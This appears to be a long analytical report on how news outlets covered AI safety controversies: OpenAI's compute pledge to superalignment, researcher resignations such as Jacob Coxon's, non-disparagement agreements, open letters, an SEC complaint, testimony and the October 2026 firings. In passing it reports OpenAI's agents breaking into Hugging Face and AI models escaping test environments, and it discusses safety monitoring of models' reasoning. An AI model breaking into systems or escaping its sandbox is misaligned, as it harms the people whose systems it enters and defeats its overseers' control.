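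The short version makes the promise sound much bigger. If the invented company with 100 units of computing a year doubled its total every year, to 200, 400 and then 800, a fifth of everything over four years would be 300 units. The pledge OpenAI made would come to 80 units on the most generous schedule and 20 on the others. A reader who knows only the headline may believe that OpenAI broke a promise several times larger than the one it made.

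Others besides OpenAI's critics also shortened the pledge. The senators used the short version in their question, and BNN Bloomberg left out "we had secured" when it reported Kwon's answer. Altman left it out too, in a post on 1 August 2024 that the Indian broadcaster NDTV reproduced. He wrote that, "as we said last july", safety work throughout OpenAI would get "at least 20% of the computing resources". OpenAI had not said that in July 2023. Altman's version has no cut-off date, so it appears to promise more compute than the original, but for a much wider range of work. He was probably summarising Kwon's letter carelessly. Even so, writers can now cite OpenAI's chief executive for the claim that the company promised 20 per cent of its compute.

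### What OpenAI could still do before July 2027

OpenAI closed the Superalignment team in May 2024, long before the four years of its compute pledge were up. That broke the pledge if OpenAI had promised the compute to the team itself. If the pledge was to work on superintelligence alignment in general, OpenAI has until July 2027 to keep it, and other teams can use the compute.

Keeping the pledge also takes a smaller share of OpenAI's compute as the company grows. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that OpenAI now has 20 times as much compute as it had in July 2023, or 2,000 units a year. The pledge would require 20 units on the smaller schedules, which is 1 per cent of one year's supply, and 80 units on the largest, which is 4 per cent. OpenAI could do almost nothing for more than three years, assign a small part of its chips to alignment research in the last few months, and still satisfy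 the pledge's literal wording.

The team aimed to solve the main technical problems by mid-2027, and Leike told Filan that it had roughly two years to work out the research before the rest became mostly engineering. Compute that arrived in the final months would have come too late for that plan and been worth much less than compute in 2023 or 2024.

OpenAI would also have to decide what counts as safety compute. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company announced a new system for monitoring its riskiest work, which adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. The figure matches the pledge only by coincidence, since it is a percentage of the monitored work and not of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The monitoring would count as safety compute under Kwon's definition, but it is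 doubtful under the 2023 wording, because the system guards models that OpenAI is building and testing now, while the pledge was for research into controlling much more capable ones. That distinction is getting harder to draw as the models improve.

Outsiders cannot verify whether OpenAI kept its pledge unless the company publishes how much compute it had secured by July 2023, how much it has since used for superintelligence alignment, and which projects that total includes.

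## How did news outlets frame the resignations of AI researchers?

Reporters could check Jan Leike's complaint about computing power because OpenAI had published a number. Most researchers who resign publicly give reporters much less to check, usually a few paragraphs about a danger or a company's attitude. Each outlet then decides what the resignation means and conveys that through framing, which is its choice of headline, context and people to quote.

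Four frames recur in the coverage:

- A warning from an insider, as in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).
- A company in turmoil. In January 2025 a subheading in Fortune read "OpenAI has suffered an exodus of safety researchers".
- A personality, or a clash between personalities, as in Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*.
- One more in a series. "Another day, another doomsday AI post," Forlini (2026) wrote in Fortune that September.

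Examples like these show that a frame exists, but not how common it is. To measure that, researchers would need a content analysis, in which they collect stories by a fixed rule and several people classify them independently. Comparing a few headlines can still test whether a frame fits the facts.

### Hinton, Leike and Adler

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google in May 2023. The New York Times headlined its story "'The Godfather of A.I.' Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead". Hinton told the newspaper he had thought general AI was decades away but now expected it sooner (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Fortune). Nobody could check his change of opinion, so the story relied on his standing in the field.

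On the day the story appeared, Hinton publicly objected that it implied he had left Google in order to criticise the company. He said he had left so that he could talk about AI's dangers without considering how this affected Google, which he said had "acted very responsibly".

When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, he wrote that he had long disagreed with its leaders over priorities, "until we reached a breaking point". Goldman and Kahn's headline, which took the phrase "shiny products" from his post, summarized it fairly. Their article also presented OpenAI as a company in turmoil, describing the boardroom crisis of November 2023 and Ilya Sutskever's disappearance from view afterwards.

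In his own farewell post, Sutskever said he was "confident" that OpenAI would build AI that was "both safe and beneficial". The two statements nearly contradict each other, yet outlets have often treated the exits as one event. In September 2026, Lichtenberg wrote that Sutskever had resigned "amid disputes over safety prioritization". Those disputes were real, but Sutskever had not given them as his reason for leaving. Nolan was more careful in January 2025, noting that Sutskever had never publicly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety.

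Nolan made that point in a Fortune story about Steven Adler, who had led safety work at OpenAI on product launches and more speculative long-term systems. The headline used the present-tense "quits", but Adler had left late the previous year and announced it on 27 January 2025. He wrote that he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development, that no lab had solved alignment, and that even a lab that wanted to be responsible would have to speed up if others cut corners.

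Adler criticized the race between labs and between countries. He wrote that "an AGI race is a very risky gamble", which Fortune's headline recast as a gamble that AI labs were taking "with humanity". The article then discussed OpenAI's scandals and its "exodus". None of the posts it quoted accused OpenAI of anything in particular, or even gave the race as Adler's reason for leaving. The framing of OpenAI as a company in turmoil came from the article's background material. This was relevant, since by Daniel Kokotajlo's count nearly half of OpenAI's long-term safety staff had left, but a hurried reader would have thought that Adler was complaining about his employer.

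### Two exits in one week of February 2026

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team until 9 February 2026. In his resignation letter, he wrote that the world was in peril. Notebookcheck reported that his concerns went beyond AI and biological weapons to connected global crises, including geopolitical tensions. He also wrote about how hard it is to live by one's values at work, even in an organisation with strong principles. That may have been a criticism of Anthropic, but he did not describe a decision that a reporter could investigate.

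Reporters could check few facts, and they sometimes got those wrong. Notebookcheck's headline overstated Sharma's role by calling him head of AI safety. Its article said he was leaving to study philosophy, but *AI Researchers Resign From Anthropic and OpenAI Citing Safety Concerns* reports that his letter mentioned poetry.

That second headline also covered Zoë Hitzig, an economist who left her research job at OpenAI the same week. She objected to OpenAI's decision to put advertising in ChatGPT. Her complaint was the easiest to check, because anyone can find out whether a product carries advertisements. But the phrase "Citing Safety Concerns" did not mention advertising, and it made her exit sound like Sharma's.

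*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026), written for Scripps News, used a similar frame. Its summary described researchers "tasked with building safety guardrails" who had walked away from OpenAI and Anthropic within a week. That description fits Sharma's job, but if Hitzig was the researcher from OpenAI, it misrepresents why she left.

Advertising can reasonably count as a safety issue, since a company that earns advertising money from its chatbot may have a reason to exploit what users confide. But this concern is different from losing control of AI or AI helping someone build a weapon, and readers need to know which one a researcher resigned over.

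Other outlets also included people who had not resigned in the series. SFist (2026) reported "another wave of AI industry insiders speaking out publicly" and began with Matt Shumer, a start-up founder who had not resigned but had written a viral post about AI taking people's jobs.

### What Jacob Coxon said, and when

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general abilities from huge amounts of data. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in 2026. In seven posts on X in September 2026, he wrote that he had resigned that day and that "neither company is acting responsibly". He said they were racing towards AI that could improve itself and "gambling with our lives".

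Outlets disagreed about the date of the announcement. Nolan put it on Monday 7 September, while ABC7's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, put it on Tuesday. The web address of Coxon's first post shows that Tuesday is correct, because X encodes the time of posting in the number in each post's address. Dividing that number by 4,194,304 (2 to the power of 22) gives the milliseconds since a fixed moment in November 2010. Coxon's first post went up at four minutes past midnight on 9 September in universal time, or 5:04 pm on Tuesday 8 September in San Francisco.

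The Wall Street Journal had the story first. Coxon told the newspaper that he did not want to take part in an industry-wide rush to build self-improving AI, according to the extract in Common Dreams. He had found Anthropic's safety efforts earnest. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reported that sceptics noticed that the Journal's exclusive appeared 18 minutes before the thread, and that three AI policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes. Coxon later said on television that he "wasn't actually hoping for any big response". That is hard to believe of someone who had arranged an exclusive with a national newspaper, although he can hardly have expected the response he got. As paddo pointed out, people with a message normally plan its release, and doing so has no bearing on whether the message is true.

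Coxon wrote that he had spent "the last three years doing pretraining research at both OpenAI and Anthropic". Some outlets, including NDTV, misread this as three years at Anthropic. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reprinted the Associated Press report under a new headline, which included the phrase "what he saw in 3 years of working at the lab". Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, as he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). TechSpot dated his move to July, which would mean he had been there about two months, but Coxon is the better source on when he started work.

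The error matters because it suggests that Coxon had observed Anthropic's conduct for a long time, when most of what he had seen was at OpenAI. He told TIME that Anthropic staff discussed the risks openly, while OpenAI was more guarded and had many more people who were there for the money or had not thought about the stakes. These are one man's impressions, and they received much less attention than the line about gambling.

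Axios called Coxon a "whistleblower" in its headline, a word that normally means someone who reveals wrongdoing. But he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He was worried about what would happen later, because a company under pressure to race has "to cut corners". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, described his criticism more precisely, writing that Coxon had called both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, but not fake.

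Axios reported that Anthropic staff must stay six months before any of their shares vest, so Coxon left with none and had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. But he still owned equity in OpenAI, which Gizmodo's account of the same interview left out.

### What his colleagues confirmed

Coxon's exit differed from earlier ones because people who still worked at Anthropic backed him under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied 83 minutes after the first post, judging by the post numbers, and Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, replied after about six hours. Lichtenberg reported that Joe Benton, a safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". This time, reporters had named corroboration within a day and did not need to rely on anonymous sources.

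Hubinger and Marks supported some of Coxon's claims more than others:

- Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hubinger replied, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade. Marks wrote that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, perhaps in the next few years.
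- Coxon wrote that executives sound sensible in the press and express fear in private. Marks came close to confirming this when he wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".
- Coxon wrote that Anthropic was locked in a race because it believed nobody else would act responsibly. Marks agreed that companies keep building out of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.
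- Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic "is trying its best", which is closer to a defence.

The two confirmed what people at the labs believe and part of the reason they continue their work. They did not confirm the accusation in Coxon's opening lines, and as Anthropic employees they could say little about OpenAI. Marks also said he was writing in a personal capacity.

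Hubinger's most important sentence was about Anthropic's work: "We do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence." He added that the company was not clearly on track to have one. This admission is stronger evidence than a personal estimate of extinction risk, because he runs much of the research and would know whether a plan existed. It also went against Anthropic's interest, since the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Stanciuc recognised this and centred the story on the admission, while most headlines featured the extinction figure.

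Nobody can check Hubinger's estimate in the same way. Axios called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but said in the same article that it was reckless not to take them seriously. Both judgements are defensible. Nolan compared Hubinger's estimate with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent put a 5 per cent chance on AI causing extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 per cent when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's estimate was a little above what many researchers had said four years earlier.

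Some outlets were also imprecise about the timeframes of the warnings. Axios began by reporting that three Anthropic researchers had warned AI "could destroy humans this decade". Coxon did write this, and Marks's "next few years" is compatible with it, but the decade Hubinger referred to runs to 2036.

How people read Hubinger's reply depended on what they already thought of Anthropic. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many saw it as either a public relations disaster or deliberate "fear marketing" ahead of the share sale. Axios rightly added that well-known figures in AI had given similar odds for years. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026) quoted the investor Azeem Azhar, who proposed a practical test. If Anthropic was being honest, he argued, the risk ought to appear in its share prospectus. A statement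 there would carry legal weight that a post on X does not.

### Anthropic's reply and the spread of the story

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately replied to the Associated Press or TIME. An Anthropic spokesperson then said that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had "always been transparent" about AI's benefits and risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company also pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy, which City AM described as setting out when to slow development. That February, however, Anthropic had dropped the policy's pledge to pause.

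The statement did not contradict Coxon or Hubinger. A company can have the strongest safeguards in its industry and still lack adequate ones.

On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that called for AI companies to slow down. The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to the blogger paddo. Paddo thought Amodei gave up nothing by agreeing, because Coxon had raised the idea of a temporary ban on improving models and Amodei had ruled out a halt to training. Coxon was less critical, and in ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) he called the essay "a substantial step" towards the slowdown he wanted.

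The thread had more than 70 million views by the next day, according to PBS News Hour. Forlini reported over 150 million on 10 September, and paddo reported 169 million on 13 September. Lichtenberg reported 6.1 million views for Leike's post and roughly one million for Sharma's in its first 48 hours. One person can account for several views, but the Associated Press reported that Coxon's posts had "reached more than 100 million people".

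There are several explanations for the difference. According to paddo, the thread spread because Coxon's colleagues confirmed it. Lichtenberg put more weight on the public mood, which had turned against data centres during 2026, and on an "availability cascade", the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for people finding a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, whatever the evidence. Coxon himself told Wired that it was "basically a question of timing", pointing to recent cases in which AI models had escaped their test environments. All of these probably contributed, and a view count cannot show how much each one mattered. Lichtenberg rightly concluded that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's reach does not make him more credible than Sharma or Hinton.

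The response was so large that coverage turned to Coxon himself. He had a Wikipedia article by Wednesday, and Gizmodo's headline called him a "Doomlord". The Information's *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw* used a milder version of the same joke. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "sanctimonious doomer posting", and TIME printed his reply that "doomer" was an odd word for views the companies' chief executives had endorsed. Altman and Amodei had indeed both signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Below its headline, Gizmodo conceded that Coxon's news was "not-at-all breaking" and that a leader at Anthropic had confirmed it.

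A week after the resignation, TIME's coverage had shifted from the man who resigned to the AI industry. The summary of Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, introduced it as an account of "the industry's growing alarm".

### Do the resignations form a series?

David Robinson, who used to write OpenAI's safety reports, was the next prominent researcher to go public, with his own article in The Atlantic in October 2026. The article let him explain himself at length before reporters summarised him. The News International still used the insider frame, with a headline about a "safety leader who led 12 launch reports". Those reports are public, so anyone can read them alongside his criticism.

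Outlets had long been presenting such exits as part of a single story. The website The State of AI called the safety resignation "a recognized genre" and linked Coxon's exit to Sharma's. Lichtenberg counted Coxon's as "at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement" since 2023. That count included the July 2026 open letter, whose signatories worked at the labs, and it reached five only if Sutskever and Leike were counted together. Lichtenberg left out Adler, although Adler had been a safety lead.

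| Person | Work | Main complaint | Aimed at the employer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI research | Dangers of AI in general | No |
| Jan Leike | Long-term safety | OpenAI put products ahead of safety | Yes |
| Steven Adler | Safety of launches and future systems | The race to build general AI | Only as one lab among several |
| Mrinank Sharma | Safeguards | Global crises; difficulty of living by one's values | Partly |
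| Zoë Hitzig | Economics research | Advertising in ChatGPT | Yes |
| Jacob Coxon | Pretraining | The race to self-improving AI | Yes, and at OpenAI |
| David Robinson | Safety reports | AI companies are not careful enough | Yes, along with other labs |

Six of the seven warned about the dangers of advanced AI when they left, so the resignations do form a loose series. But only Leike and Robinson clearly fit the story many headlines imply, of a safety researcher quitting over an employer's safety record. Neither count includes the three researchers OpenAI dismissed that October, because they did not resign.

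Even if the resignations form a loose series, they don't show that safety researchers are leaving faster than other staff. Reporters hear about the people who post a warning, and rarely about those who leave quietly or stay. Establishing whether there is an exodus would require comparing departure rates across a whole company, as Kokotajlo tried to do for one group at OpenAI.

Reporting Coxon's resignation as one in a series also obscures what was new about it. ABC News called him "a former safety researcher", but he had helped make the models more capable. Booth (2026), in *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, a TIME article that The Bhutanese reprinted, took this as a sign that concern had spread beyond the safety teams. One resignation is weak evidence for that, but Coxon also said that he had discussed his decision with many colleagues before leaving, and that most agreed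 the risks were serious and had accepted that the race would go on with or without them.

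## What did open letters, complaints and testimony add?

Jacob Coxon's posts gave reporters one man's view of two companies. Other insiders have leaked contracts, signed joint letters, complained to a regulator and testified, and each of these supports different claims. A reporter with a leaked contract can state as fact what a company demanded of its staff. An open letter shows only how many people were willing to sign it. A complaint lets a reporter write that somebody has accused the company of breaking a particular law. Testimony comes from a named person who risks prosecution for lying.

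### OpenAI's exit agreements

When Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, hardly anyone who had worked at OpenAI would talk about the company. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), published on 17 May, gave OpenAI's exit agreement as a reason. The agreement forbade former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity (the shares they had already earned), which for many was probably worth millions of dollars.

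Piper had seen the agreement, so the story did not depend on anyone's memory of it. Daniel Kokotajlo had also confirmed publicly that he gave up what would probably have become a huge sum of money to leave without signing the agreement.

After the story came out, OpenAI told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company understood this as a policy change. When asked whether it was, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." OpenAI may well have been telling the truth about the past, but a threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out.

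Sam Altman apologised the next day. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier.

On 22 May the news site Vox, which had published Piper's first article, reported on hundreds of pages of leaked documents that made this hard to believe. They included:

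- a letter, with the signatures of Kwon and the head of human resources, that told leavers to sign a release within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested equity;
- the secret non-disclosure agreement, which Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed;
- the founding documents of the company that handles OpenAI's equity, which Altman signed on 10 April 2023. They gave OpenAI several ways to take equity back, and let it reduce a dismissed employee's holding to zero "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company".

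Gizmodo wrote that the documents "suggest Altman did know". His signature shows that he approved the text, but not that he read it closely, and chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers have drafted. But an employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity, as this clause did, was "egregious and unusual". When Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses had got into the documents without Altman's knowledge, the company did not answer directly.

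In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. In an attached declaration, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had since joined its competitor Anthropic, accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the exit practices (Fortune, 2025). Markov's accusation and the signatures are good reasons to doubt Altman's denial, but nobody has published a message or meeting note showing that he knew.

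Emails that Vox reviewed are harder to explain as an oversight. In two cases OpenAI gave departing employees seven days to sign, and when one person asked for two more weeks, a representative wrote that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity". Another former employee declined to sign and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and told him he would not be eligible for future tender offers, the occasional sales in which staff of a private company can sell their shares. An employee excluded from these sales might own millions of dollars in shares without being able to sell any, and OpenAI could still truthfully say that it had never taken anyone's equity.

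OpenAI gave way within a week of the first story. On the evening of 22 May, Vox updated its report with a statement from the company promising to release former employees from their agreement not to criticise it. The next day CNBC (2024) saw the memo that OpenAI was sending them. In it, the company said it would not cancel vested equity, and would not enforce the non-disparagement clauses unless the company and the employee had each promised not to criticise the other. Because of that exception, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered "a majority" of past employees. By the end of July, however, OpenAI was telling senators that it had voided the clauses for all current and former employees, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2024), so it had either dropped the exception or not mentioned it.

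The memo did not settle whether former employees could sell equity in tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox that they had been able to sell in the past and that OpenAI did not expect that to change, but did not promise that it wouldn't. William Saunders, a safety researcher who had signed the agreement when he left in February, was still worried in June. He told TIME that because of the interview he "might never be able to access vested equity worth millions of dollars".

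### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven signed by name, including Kokotajlo and Saunders. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either lab to sign by name.

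The letter contains no allegation against a particular company. Its signatories warned of dangers ranging from misinformation to human extinction, and wrote that AI companies knew a great deal about these risks that they could not be relied on to share. They asked the companies to accept four principles:

- no agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no loss of vested benefits for making it;
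- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
- freedom to raise concerns in public, as long as trade secrets stay protected;
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The New York Times article that accompanied the letter, republished by the NZ Herald (2024), contained a specific allegation, which the letter did not. Kokotajlo said that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022, and that staff believed the test had bypassed a safety review.

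The allegations contained few specifics, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) pointed out the same day. The newsletter predicted that anyone hoping for "jaw-dropping allegations" would be disappointed, because Kokotajlo had made one specific complaint and Microsoft denied it. Microsoft later withdrew its denial, according to the Office of Senator Warren, so the one checkable claim held up better than Platformer had reason to expect.

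Platformer also reported the signatories' explanation that their contracts forbade them to say more. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had promised to stop enforcing its non-disparagement clauses, which restrict criticism, but the signatories were complaining about "broad confidentiality agreements", which restrict the disclosure of facts. A former employee could now call OpenAI reckless, as Kokotajlo did, and still risk breaking a contract by describing what happened in a particular meeting or test.

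The explanation does not address Platformer's other criticism, that such letters have "surprisingly little to say about what safe development might actually look like". The signatories could have described good practice without revealing anyone's secrets. They chose instead to write about the right to speak, a narrower subject that reporters could follow up by checking whether a company accepts the four principles.

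OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also had an anonymous hotline for staff. It later told senators that it had introduced the hotline in March 2024, before the exit agreements became public.

That August, the Office of Senator Warren made the letter sound more pointed than it was, writing that the group had announced they had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". The letter does not contain that sentence, and two of the signatories had never been listed as OpenAI staff. The words closely resemble what Kokotajlo had posted about his own reasons for quitting.

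### The complaint to the SEC

The signatories had argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were too narrow, because they focus on illegal activity and many of the risks of AI are not yet regulated. Whistleblowers avoided this problem in a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, by alleging that OpenAI's contracts were themselves illegal. The Washington Post published a copy of their letter to the SEC's chair, dated 1 July 2024.

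Unlike the open letter, the complaint contained precise allegations. The Office of Senator Warren quoted four of them:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed OpenAI's consent before they could give confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep agreements confidential even though the agreements themselves contained securities violations.
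- Employees had to waive payments that Congress had intended as an incentive to report wrongdoing.

A lawyer with copies of the contracts could check each of these four claims. Piper had already reported that departing employees had to keep the agreement secret, but the claims about prior consent and waived payments went beyond the two Vox articles. None of the four is about AI safety, and all would apply equally to a bank with the same contracts. The whistleblowers connected them to safety in more general terms, warning of a "code of silence" that had led to many past disasters.

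Reporters could therefore write that OpenAI had been accused of breaking a specific federal rule, but not that it had done so. The SEC investigates in private, and an accusation can stay unresolved for years.

OpenAI did not concede the point in its reply to senators on 31 July, but said its employee handbook now banned retaliation and made clear that staff could report to any government agency. Senator Warren's office asked which would apply if the handbook and an employment contract conflicted. This was the right question, because an employee deciding whether to call a regulator will worry more about the contract.

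### Saunders in the Senate

On 17 September 2024 Saunders testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee, at a hearing on what insiders knew about AI. He had earlier signed an agreement never to criticise OpenAI, and had then signed the June letter under his own name. Witnesses who knowingly lie to Congress can face criminal charges. Testimony is also easier for news outlets to report, because US law generally protects fair and accurate reports of official proceedings, even when the outlet hasn't confirmed a witness's allegations.

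Much of *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) expressed general concern. Saunders told senators that companies were raising billions of dollars to build artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". His most specific allegation was that, for long periods while he worked at OpenAI, security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4.

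Saunders's testimony about weak security at OpenAI bears on a safety commitment, because the company had promised the White House in July 2023 that it would protect its model weights. But he did not say when the weaknesses existed, and most of his three years at OpenAI came before that promise. His testimony is good evidence that security was poor at some point. A reporter would still need the dates to show that OpenAI had broken the promise.

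### More than 1,300 signatures

By July 2026, signing an open letter had become much more common. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, more than 1,300 employees of AI labs signed Pacing the Frontier, by Nolan's count in Fortune. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a later letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, reports that 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI. Two years earlier, only four current OpenAI employees had signed "Right to Warn", all anonymously.

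Outlets described the signatories' request differently. Nolan reported a call for tools to slow down automated AI development, while NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) described a call for the slowdown itself. Someone can want the tools without wanting to use them yet, so a headline count of signatories means little unless readers know which text they signed.

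The new letter made a demand about policy and did not expose anything a lab had done. Signers did not have to reveal confidential facts, so signing was probably easier than filing a complaint or giving an on-the-record interview. The letter showed that concern about the pace of development was widespread inside the labs, far beyond the handful of people who had resigned, but not whether any company had kept its promises.

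### The firings of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She had also coined the term "pacing", which the July letter made popular.

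OpenAI told CBS News that an investigation had "confirmed that these individuals mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". A week later the three researchers published an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and posted their own accounts of events on X.

| Person | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still being developed |
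| Mikita Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations, with the implication that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared them, and he removed sensitive details from documents before sending them out |
| Jasmine Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported the mistake within minutes |

The three also denied leaking to The Information, which had published a story on 1 September about security concerns over OpenAI's Astra model. They wrote that the story had harmed their efforts to get AI companies to keep their models monitorable, meaning that people can read a model's written reasoning and catch bad behaviour. They had also heard rumours that a board-level memo had been shared, but said OpenAI had never raised this with them.

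OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News reported. It told NPR that all three had violated its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations, including that OpenAI keep working with outside auditors.

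The two accounts contradict each other less than the headlines suggested. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues wrote that they did not "believe" they had gone outside their jobs, that Korbak "made every effort" to stay within the policies "as they then stood", and that Balesni had kept to the company's norms at the time. They did not say that they had followed every written rule, so their statements could all be true even if they had broken one that nobody used to enforce. In that case, OpenAI could be right about the violation, and the researchers could be right that it had punished them for normal conduct.

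Balesni also made a larger claim about motive, saying that OpenAI had fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". One way to test this would be to check how OpenAI treated other employees who had shared similar information for commercial reasons. ABC News put "in dispute over AI risks" in its headline, which comes close to accepting the researchers' explanation, although the article also reported OpenAI's denial.

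Forlini (2026) was more careful in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, using the words "nothing concrete" in a subheading about the reasons for the firings. OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or which rule they broke. The researchers have not published the messages and documents they sent to outsiders, or named the senior people who they say supported Balesni's work. METR would know what Korbak told it, but declined to comment to NPR.

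Wang's case would be the easiest to settle. If her account is right, OpenAI has timestamped copies of her requests to the IT department and her message to the executive. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep personnel matters private, but it publicly accused three people of misconduct and has so far given the public no evidence.

The researchers' letter doesn't mention what happened to their equity. That would be worth asking about, because the documents Altman signed in 2023 gave OpenAI the right to wipe out the equity of anyone it dismissed.

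### What witnesses said under oath

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started xAI, sued OpenAI, Altman, Greg Brockman and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying the company's nonprofit mission. He wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and the reversal of OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business. The trial began in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Several people whom reporters had covered mainly through anonymous sources and short public statements had to answer questions under oath.

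Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave the most specific testimony about safety. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, she said in a video deposition that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviews models before release. She said this was incorrect, and when asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Her account of a conversation she took part in is much stronger evidence than Kokotajlo's more general complaint in 2024 that OpenAI's safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down, but it does not by itself show that anyone released an unsafe model.

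Murati now runs Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company, so she had a commercial reason to want OpenAI to lose. But she also testified that Musk had created "chaos" among OpenAI's executives, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). That testimony makes it harder to dismiss her as a witness friendly to Musk.

The trial also confirmed part of what the press had reported about Altman's dismissal in November 2023. At the time, the board wrote only that he was "not consistently candid". Former board members testified that they had removed him over a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", Bloomberg reported. Sutskever said he had thought about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the vote.

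The witnesses' main complaint was that they could not trust or oversee Altman, which complicates the popular story that the board fired him to protect safety. If he misled people about a review, as Murati said he had, that would harm safety, but it would also harm any other part of the company that relied on honest information. Sutskever's testimony about Altman's leadership also did not establish why Sutskever himself resigned six months after the firing.

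Altman rejected the attacks on his character. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Much of the coverage focused on the contest between Altman and Musk, and Ars Technica's *Altman forced to confront claims at OpenAI trial* (2026) put the accusation that Altman was a "prolific liar" in its headline. The reported testimony did not resolve two of the main questions from 2024: how much computing power the Superalignment team had received, and whether Altman had known about the threat to former employees' equity.

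The jury found for OpenAI on Musk's legal claims. Those claims did not depend on whether Altman had misled Murati about a safety review, so the verdict neither confirms nor refutes her account.

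## How did reporters learn that safety testing had been cut short?

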